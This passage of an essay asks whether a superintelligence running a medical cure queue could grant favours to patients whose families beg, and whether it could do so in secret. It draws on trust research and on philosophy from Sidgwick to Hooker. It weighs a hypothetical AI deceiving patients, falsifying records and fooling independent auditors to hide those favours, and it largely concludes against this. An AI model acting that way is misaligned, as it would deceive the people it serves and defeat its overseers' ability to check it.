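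It is also unclear how much of this would change people's behaviour. In studies that follow the same people over time, those who see an authority as legitimate are more likely to obey the law later, but a direct link between fair treatment and obedience is hard to find. For patients in the queue, obeying mostly means waiting their turn and being honest about their illness. The system could easily detect a lie, so patients who lost faith in it might have few ways to do harm.

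### An adviser who broke the rules

In May 2020 the British government faced a test of what happens when someone close to power seems exempt from the rules. During a national lockdown, Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, had driven about 420 km from London to his family's estate with his young son and his wife, who had suspected Covid-19. Newspapers published the story on 22 May. Other officials who broke the rules had apologised and resigned, but Cummings kept his job.

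*The Cummings effect* (Fancourt, Steptoe and Wright, 2020) is based on 220,755 survey responses from 40,597 people, who were asked between 24 April and 11 June how confident they were that the government could handle the pandemic. Average confidence in England, rated from 1 to 7, fell by 0.4 points from 21 to 25 May, according to BloombergQuint's *Cummings Effect Hit Confidence in Johnson's U.K. Government*. That is the same as four in ten people lowering their rating by one point.

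People in Scotland and Wales rated their own governments, which had nothing to do with Cummings, and their confidence did not fall in the same way. People also did not become less confident in the health service or in their access to food and medicine. A general loss of hope about the pandemic is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

The fall in confidence may have had other causes too. England's government had begun to relax its lockdown earlier in May, while Scotland and Wales were more cautious. Confidence in England also fell after that announcement, but it had steadied by the time the Cummings story broke. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news organisations also fell, by 11 percentage points between April and late May. Still, the sudden fall in England came just as public interest in Cummings peaked, so the scandal probably caused much of it.

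Confidence had not recovered by 17 June, almost four weeks after the story appeared. The only longer-term evidence comes from a different survey that asked a different question. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* (Boehm, Boadu and colleagues, 2023) tracked trust among people in England from October 2020 to December 2021. The share who trusted the government to control the virus rose from 28% at the start of January 2021 to 44% by late March, when vaccination was well under way and infections were falling. By December it had dropped to about a third. The scandal may have done lasting damage, since trust never returned to the levels of the first wave, but good results could evidently restore some trust.

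Fancourt and colleagues also worried that people would stop following the rules. Compliance was already falling before the scandal, and over the next three weeks the gap in compliance between England and the other two nations widened. The rules also differed between the nations, so it is difficult to say how much of the widening was due to Cummings.

This is in some ways a poor comparison with the girl's cure, because Cummings broke a rule for his own family's benefit and the government protected him afterwards. Nobody begged an authority for mercy. But the resemblance is still uncomfortably close. Cummings said he had feared nobody would be able to look after his son, and that the guidance allowed for exceptional circumstances. Many parents with the same fear had stayed at home because they did not know they had any alternative. The mother of the child at place 52,000, who thought begging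 was useless, would have much the same complaint.

In *Public opinion about the UK government during COVID-19*, Wright, Burton and colleagues (2022) used software to sort about 4,000 written answers from people in England into topics. One topic covered a loss of faith in the government, particularly over Cummings. Others covered contracts for ministers' friends, rules that kept changing, and selfish people who took advantage of exemptions. The last complaint is about fellow citizens, so an exception can damage social trust even if the authority meant well. The survey did not ask directly about the government, and those who brought it up had unusually little confidence in it, so we can't tell from their answers how common these views were.

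### Cheating and skipping in organ transplants

People who lose trust in how scarce organs are shared out can refuse to donate, so organ donation is a better test of behaviour than most surveys. In 2012 Germans learned that some doctors had falsified patients' records to move them up the waiting list. Donations dropped markedly that year and remained low. In 2017 there were 797 donors, while 9,697 patients were waiting.

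Many people blamed the scandal. Esser, Kolbrink and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of underidentification of potential organ donors in German hospitals*, give reasons to doubt this. Public support for donation stayed high in surveys, and the number of people with donor cards almost doubled in a decade. The decline in donations also began in 2010, two years before the scandal. From 2010 to 2015, the number of patients who could potentially have donated rose by 13.9%, but hospitals reported 18.6% fewer of them to the organisation that arranges donations. The chance that a hospital would report a potential donor had therefore changed by a factor of

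0.814 / 1.139 ≈ 0.71,

a fall of almost 30%. If doctors never raise the subject, a family's trust in the waiting list makes no difference.

Hospitals are only part of the explanation. *How Large is the Potential of Brain Dead Donors* (Englbrecht, Schrader and colleagues, 2023) examined 300 potential donors at seven university hospitals in 2020 and 2021. Only 69 became donors, and in 190 cases (63%) there was no consent. When the patient had left no decision, only a third of families agreed to donation, although 82% of Germans had a positive attitude to it in a survey. People who support donation in a survey may still refuse it when they have to decide for a relative.

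Neither study compared families' decisions before and after 2012, so neither can show how many refused because of the scandal. Englbrecht and colleagues say their data cannot answer this, but that surveys suggest confidence recovered quickly. The scandal may also have made some doctors reluctant to raise the subject of donation, in which case hospitals' failure to report donors would partly be an effect of lost trust. The German case therefore gives only weak support to the claim that favours lead to deaths by making people less willing to cooperate. It also involved fraud, which would alarm people more than an exception made openly.

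In the United States, skipping the transplant list became common without any fraud. The organisations that collect organs are supposed to offer each one to patients in a ranked order. They can depart from that order when they think an organ will otherwise go to waste, for instance because several hospitals have turned down a kidney and time is running out. The share of organs they allocated out of order rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024, and has since fallen. Some of those organs might otherwise have helped nobody. But a patient who was passed over could not easily tell whether the organisation had saved a kidney from being wasted or done a favour for a hospital it liked working with.

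Unusually large numbers of Americans withdrew from organ donor registries in 2025, after reports that some patients had shown signs of life while staff were preparing to remove their organs. Someone who fears that doctors might give up on them too soon has a reason to withdraw even if the waiting list is fair. The withdrawals show that people will act when they lose trust, but not that letting some patients skip the list would cause people to withdraw.

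### When refusal costs trust

People can also lose trust in an authority that refuses to make exceptions. In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel A-levels, its school-leaving exams. Teachers estimated their students' grades, and the exams regulator, Ofqual, adjusted them with an algorithm that relied heavily on each school's past results. The algorithm lowered about 39% of the teachers' estimates. An outstanding student at a school with a poor record could lose a university place because earlier students there had done badly.

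Students protested in the streets, and within days the government backed down and gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. The algorithm was a general rule that singled out nobody, and Ofqual had designed it to keep standards consistent. Students still rejected it because they could see that it took too little account of their own work. The protests were not simply a reaction to rigidity, since the algorithm was also unequal in practice. It gave more weight to teachers' estimates in small classes, which are more common at private schools.

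The government gave way to public pressure without doing anyone a favour, because it changed the rule for everybody instead of raising the grades of only the students who complained the loudest. This had drawbacks, since grades rose sharply and universities had to find room for more students than they expected. The comparison with miracles is also limited, because a university place is easier to add than a cure.

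Experiments confirm that consistency does not protect an authority's legitimacy if people think its rules are wrong. In *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, about 500 people judged a police department that punished certain acts. They rated the department's legitimacy at 3.36 on average when they morally agreed with the acts, compared with 4.50 when they disagreed. Fair procedures made a smaller difference, raising the rating from 3.57 to 4.29. The procedures helped about equally whether or not people agreed with the acts, so they did not cancel the damage from punishing something people thought was right.

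Refusing to move the girl up is not a punishment. But if most patients believe a dying child should go before people who can wait, letting her die would offend their sense of right and wrong, even if the system followed the queue correctly. The second premise of the argument from consent covers only the trust the system would lose by making an exception. The system should compare that with the trust it would lose by refusing.

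People may be particularly quick to suspect a machine of overlooking what is special about them. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were reluctant to rely on automated medical care partly because they thought it would neglect their unique circumstances. The reluctance faded when the researchers described the care as tailored to each patient. Similarly, *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) found that employees thought decisions by algorithms were less fair than the same decisions by people, because they believed that algorithms ignored context.

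Both studies predate AI systems that can discuss someone's situation with them at length. A superintelligence could know more about the girl than her doctors or even her father, so the belief that it had overlooked something would usually be false. Her father might still believe it if all he ever received was a number in a queue.

Letting people make their case could help even if the answer were still no. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their opinion about a task before the experimenter decided how much work to set. Others could speak only after the decision, when it was too late to change it, and a third group had no chance to speak. The students who spoke after the decision considered the process fairer than the third group did, but less fair than the first group did.

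This finding gives the system a reason to listen to the father, although it already knows everything he can tell it. But it should not rely too heavily on the effect. Nivette and colleagues report that combinations of respectful and fair treatment improve people's attitudes fairly consistently, but that results for single elements, such as being heard, are more mixed. The students were also arguing about a little extra work, whereas the father will lose his daughter. If he found out that the system had decided before he spoke, he might feel tricked.

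### Suspicion of a system with nothing to gain

When a human official does someone a favour, people have good reason to wonder what the official got in return. Rothstein and Teorell use a definition under which officials are corrupt when they depart from impartiality for private gain. A benevolent superintelligence that cured the girl because her father begged would be partial but not corrupt, since it would want nothing from him.

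The waiting-room experiment suggests that this difference matters, since the students cared far more about bribes than about pleas. Cummings was looking after his own family, and the German doctors falsified records for their own patients. Much of the damage in these cases may therefore come from self-interest or deceit, so we should not expect an open act of mercy by a benevolent system to do as much damage.

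That reassurance depends on people knowing that the system is benevolent. Eek and Rothstein describe research by the psychologist Kees van den Bos and colleagues, who told some participants whether they could trust an authority and told others nothing. Fair procedures affected how people judged the outcome only when they had not been told whether the authority was trustworthy. Patients who were certain of the system's goodwill might accept the girl's cure without asking how it had reached its decision. Those who were unsure would look at how it treated people, because they would have little other evidence of its intentions.

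Many people would be unsure why a superintelligence had granted a favour, because they cannot examine its motives and it would be intelligent enough to hide bad ones. In an ordinary corruption case, investigators can at least inspect the official's bank account. Even someone who did not think the superintelligence wanted money might suspect that it rewarded flattery, served the company that built it or was testing how far it could bend its own rules. People could take a favour as evidence for any of these suspicions.

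A superintelligence would also have more at stake if people lost trust in it. In 2020, people in England could lose confidence in ministers and still trust the health service, and Scotland and Wales had their own governments. If one system ran the hospitals, the courts and the food supply, people who stopped trusting it over the queue might stop trusting it about everything. Dividing the work among several systems would be safer if they were independent enough for people to judge them separately.

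The system would have one advantage over almost any government because it would go on curing 1,000 people a day. If trust in British ministers could rise during a successful vaccination programme, patients might forgive a single favour after watching the queue move on time for a few months. A second and a third would be harder to forgive, because each would make it seem more likely that the system regularly did favours.

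## Whether favours could be granted in secret

The studies of the Cummings scandal measured what happened after people found out. A superintelligence could try to keep its favours secret. It could cure the girl overnight and leave her doctors to record an unexplained recovery. Her father would credit God or luck, no other parent would learn that begging works, and the parents of the child at place 52,000 would see nothing to be angry about.

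The system would also have to deceive people other than the father about where the cure came from, because it publishes a record of its cures. If the girl secretly takes one of today's places, the system has to give 39 patients a false reason for their extra day's wait or falsify the record. If it has a 1,001st cure to spare, it has to conceal this from the patient at place 1,001, who could have had it today.

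### Acts that are right only if nobody knows

The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave the classic defence of acting in secret in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). If consequences decide what is right, and publicity changes the consequences, an act may be right in secret that would be wrong to do openly or even to recommend privately. Sidgwick knew that most people reject this idea, and he thought their rejection useful because people who hide their wrongdoing escape the disapproval that might restrain them. He concluded that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right "should itself be kept comparatively secret".

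He also thought justified cases were rare. Like Schauer, he regarded most exceptions as new rules. His example is a voter who lies about how he voted in a secret ballot. If the purpose of the ballot justifies his lie, it justifies the same lie by every other voter. An exception for patients who would die waiting likewise applies to every patient in that position, so the system does not need to hide it.

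Other exceptions are harmless only because they are few. An army might break a bridge by marching over it, but that is no reason for a single traveller to stay off. The bedridden woman who wants to be well for her son's wedding is like the traveller. Moving her up the queue would harm hardly anyone, although moving up everybody with a similar wish would achieve little.

People can accept some exceptions openly. Sidgwick's example was celibacy, which would be disastrous if everyone chose it. Accepting it in a few people does not weaken the desire to marry in the rest. Lying is different, because people would become less reluctant to lie if everyone agreed that they could lie whenever they liked. Patients' willingness to wait is probably more like honesty than like the desire to marry. If they learned that the system let a few people skip the wait because they wanted to badly enough, fewer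 would wait quietly. A favour to the woman might therefore be harmless only if it stayed secret.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, defends Sidgwick. A critic's blog post, *Singer and the Noble Lie*, quotes their hardest case, in which a surgeon could kill a man she is operating on, without anyone suspecting, and use his organs to save four other patients. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this would be right, but only if she can expect perfect secrecy, and they would not recommend it to others. Curing the girl is much easier to defend, since other patients only have to wait a day. But anyone who is sure that the surgeon would be committing murder has a reason to doubt the theory that supports both acts.

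The blog post also shows a problem with defending secrecy openly. Singer used to argue that people must give away all their surplus money, but in a debate with the blogger he suggested about 10% of income. The blogger concluded that Singer was hiding his real view for the greater good. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* includes a passage from 2002 in which Singer had written that people should advocate a less demanding morality if doing so would have better results. A reader of the blog replied that Singer had merely changed his emphasis. Singer could not easily settle the matter by denying the charge, because he would also deny it if it were true. A system known to approve of secret favours would face the same suspicion even if it had never granted one.

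### A god that hides

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a "protector god", an AI that constantly helps people in secret. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling that they control their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

Tegmark sees serious drawbacks to keeping the AI hidden. The AI has to allow some suffering that it could prevent, because preventing all of it would reveal the AI's existence. People also have to live without most of its technology, since it can share an invention only by giving hints that help them discover it themselves. It may even hold back human science so that nobody becomes able to detect it.

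Everyone knows the system in the example exists, but it too could hide a cure only where luck was a believable explanation. If one patient in 1,000 recovers from the girl's disease unaided, her recovery might not attract much attention. If nobody had ever recovered from it, specialists would want to study her, and the system might have to let her die to keep its cures secret. It would then be choosing whom to save partly by whether their recovery could be explained as luck.

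A cure disguised as luck would also mislead people about medicine. If the girl had started a herbal diet the week before, her parents might credit the diet, and other families might try it instead of a treatment that relieved their children's symptoms. Her doctors could make the same mistake about an experimental drug. The system could prevent these mistakes only by deceiving the parents and doctors again or telling them the truth.

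### The risk of discovery

Suppose each secret favour has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposure, whatever happens with the others. The chance that at least one of 10,000 favours comes to light is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

| Number of secret favours | Chance of at least one exposure, at 1 in 10,000 each | Chance at 1 in 1,000,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
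| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

At one favour a day, the system would reach 10,000 in about 27 years, and exposure would become more likely than not after 19.

If one secret favour were exposed, people would question every past stroke of luck. Those who had recovered would wonder whether the system had favoured them, and bereaved families would wonder whether it had considered their relative and chosen someone else. This would probably do more damage than an open favour, because people would also know that the system had lied to them.

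Even so, these odds do not rule out secrecy. If a day's delay carries a 0.1% risk of death, 10,000 favours like the girl's would save an expected 9,610 lives. With a 63% chance of exposure, discovery would have to cause about 15,200 deaths to outweigh that gain. This could happen if large numbers of people began to avoid the system's cures, but they would have no other source of cures. A better objection is that the system could save the same patients openly by treating the dying first. Secret favours would then help only people whom no acceptable rule covers, such as the woman with the wedding, and most of them have much less at stake than their lives.

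A superintelligence might get the risk of discovery for each favour far below 1 in 10,000, because it could predict who would investigate and choose its cases accordingly. But a series of favours can leave a pattern even if each one looks innocent. Suppose the families of 10,000 dying patients beg for a cure, and about ten of the patients would recover anyway. If the system secretly cures 20 more, 30 recover. Chance alone would produce 30 or more recoveries only about once in four million times, so a statistician would know that something was wrong, even without knowing which patients the system had cured.

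The system could hide the pattern by secretly curing the same proportion of patients whose families never begged. But begging would then improve nobody's chances, and the favours would become a secret lottery. To hide the pattern while still favouring those whose families begged, the system would have to falsify the records the statistician used.

To grant favours in secret, the superintelligence would also have to deceive any independent body that people had set up to check its cures. If it could do that reliably, it could deceive the same body about anything else. So if the risk of exposure were negligible, people would have lost their means of holding the system to its rules, whether or not they knew it.

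### Policies that could not survive publication

Some objections to secret favours would apply even if the favours could never be discovered. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. For example, a state that intends to break its promises whenever its survival is at stake could not announce this, because other states would then avoid making alliances with it. Similarly, the system might run a first-come queue in public while secretly curing whoever pleads best. If it published that principle, patients would stop believing the record of cures and start pleading.

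According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), one difficulty with Kant's test is that some innocent plans also depend on secrecy. Police who announced the date of a raid on the mafia would find nobody there, but the raid is not unjust. The philosopher David Luban suggests that a plan's need for secrecy is a sign of injustice only if people who knew about the plan would resist it at least partly on good moral grounds. The mafia has no such grounds for fleeing, but the other child's parents have them for objecting to the girl's cure.

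The other difficulty is that the test's result can depend on how broadly the principle is stated. "The system may sometimes do good without announcing it" might pass, while "The system will secretly cure whoever pleads best" fails. Kant also warned that passing the test does not make a principle just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide its plans. Similarly, a system that nobody could remove could openly announce that it would cure its flatterers first.

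Rawls built a similar requirement into his theory of justice. People choosing principles for their society must assume that everyone will know the principles. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes this from two weaker requirements. The weakest rules out a moral theory only if it could require everyone not to believe it, and the second rules out a theory that could require even some people not to believe it. Rawls's version is stricter still, since it also requires that people can acknowledge the principles to one another. A theory that recommends secret favours could meet the weakest requirement, because the system could still believe it, but it fails the other two if the patients must not believe it.

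Eggleston argues against all three, and thinks that even the most plausible begs the question and demands too much. A moral theory could be true even if believing it harmed people. But Rawls was writing about principles for a society's institutions, and the queue is an institution that patients accepted because of its published rule. Patients can demand that it be run openly without claiming that every moral truth must be suitable to make public.

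### Rulers who know better

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, called Sidgwick's outlook "Government House utilitarianism", a reference to colonial rule. It divides people into an elite who understand the real reasons for moral rules and a larger group who simply follow them. Williams objected that on this view it does not matter whether a society is transparent to its members. He also thought that Sidgwick had a deluded idea of what the elite would be like.

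That last criticism has less force against a superintelligence, which really would know more than everyone else. But even a wise colonial governor's subjects had grounds for complaint if he secretly set the law aside for their own good, because they could not argue with him about it.

*Publicity in morality* (2010), Brad Hooker's reply to Lazari-Radek and Singer, argues that moral rules must be suitable for people to know, teach and use in justifying themselves to one another. Hooker returned to the dispute in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (2016), after Lazari-Radek and Singer had developed their view in a book. Like Smart, Lazari-Radek and Singer say that the public should sometimes condemn a justified secret breach if it is discovered. They also accept that blaming someone for following the best public rules would rarely make sense.

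Hooker replies that people normally think blame depends on what someone has done, rather than on whether blaming them would be useful. If the best public rules settle when someone deserves blame, he argues, they should also settle what is wrong. On his view, it would be wrong for the system to cure the girl secretly if the best public rule for the queue would not move her up, even if doing so did more good.

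Lazari-Radek and Singer imagine a world with one genius and a million people of very low intelligence, an example that fits a superintelligence better than it fits any human. The best rules for that world would have to be simple enough for the million to follow, yet it seems odd that the genius must follow them too. Hooker concedes that his theory is less compelling there, and that what morality requires of someone far more intelligent than everybody else is a very different question from the one he was trying to answer.

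In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi (2021) offers an objection that does not depend on people being equally intelligent. Moral theories distribute benefits and burdens, and Cholbi argues that whether a burden is justified depends partly on what the person bearing it could accept. An authority cannot justify a burden to people while hiding the reasons for it. One of the 39 patients might gladly wait a day to save a child, while another might have good grounds to refuse. If the system tells them both that a machine has broken down, neither can judge the real reason. A consequentialist could reply that the system can predict what they would say, but being able to predict their answers is a poor reason to lie to them when it could ask.

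### Steering one's own life in fact

Yudkowsky's objection to secret help also applies if nobody ever discovers the secret. In *Free to Optimize*, he considers an AI that pretends it will not rescue people, so that they keep relying on themselves, but rescues them anyway. He remarks that such pretence did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who each ran the American central bank. A superintelligence might lie better, but people care about what is true as well as what they believe. Someone who wants a love affair with a real person does not want a convincing puppet, and people may likewise want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

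This is a weak reason to refuse the girl, since her father would surely rather be misled about why she survived than lose her. The objection is much stronger against a system that secretly sends customers to a struggling shop and lets the owner believe she has a talent for business.

It also applies to the other patients, because they are supposed to decide whether the queue should continue. If the record omits favours that were granted, they may vote to keep the queue because they wrongly believe it grants none.

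Yudkowsky adds that if people are sure they do not want to be fooled in this way, the designers can build the system to respect that. People could instead agree in advance to leave some good luck unexplained. They might accept a few secret cures a year, chosen by lot, for the pleasure of living in a world with surprises. They would have much less reason to accept secret cures for people who begged, because everyone would then have to beg in case it helped.

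### Private names under a public rule

Critics of secret favours can still accept privacy for the girl. Under the published rule "Whoever would die before their turn goes first", the system could announce how many people went first each day and tell the 39 patients that the rule had delayed them. It would not have to name the girl or her illness.

The system would need to be consistent, because if it answered questions about most patients but refused to discuss the girl, her neighbours could guess why. American agencies sometimes avoid the same problem by refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such a practice can be compatible with publicity if people can openly debate the grounds for secrecy and there are procedures to check how officials apply those grounds. The system could likewise refuse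 to confirm or deny that any patient had gone first.

Privacy could also hide favours, so somebody independent would have to see the names. Doctors bound by confidentiality could check a random sample of the exceptions. If one exception in 100 were a favour, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. But the doctors could not rely on the system's records, and they would have to examine each patient before the cure, because afterwards there might be no sign that the patient had ever been ill.
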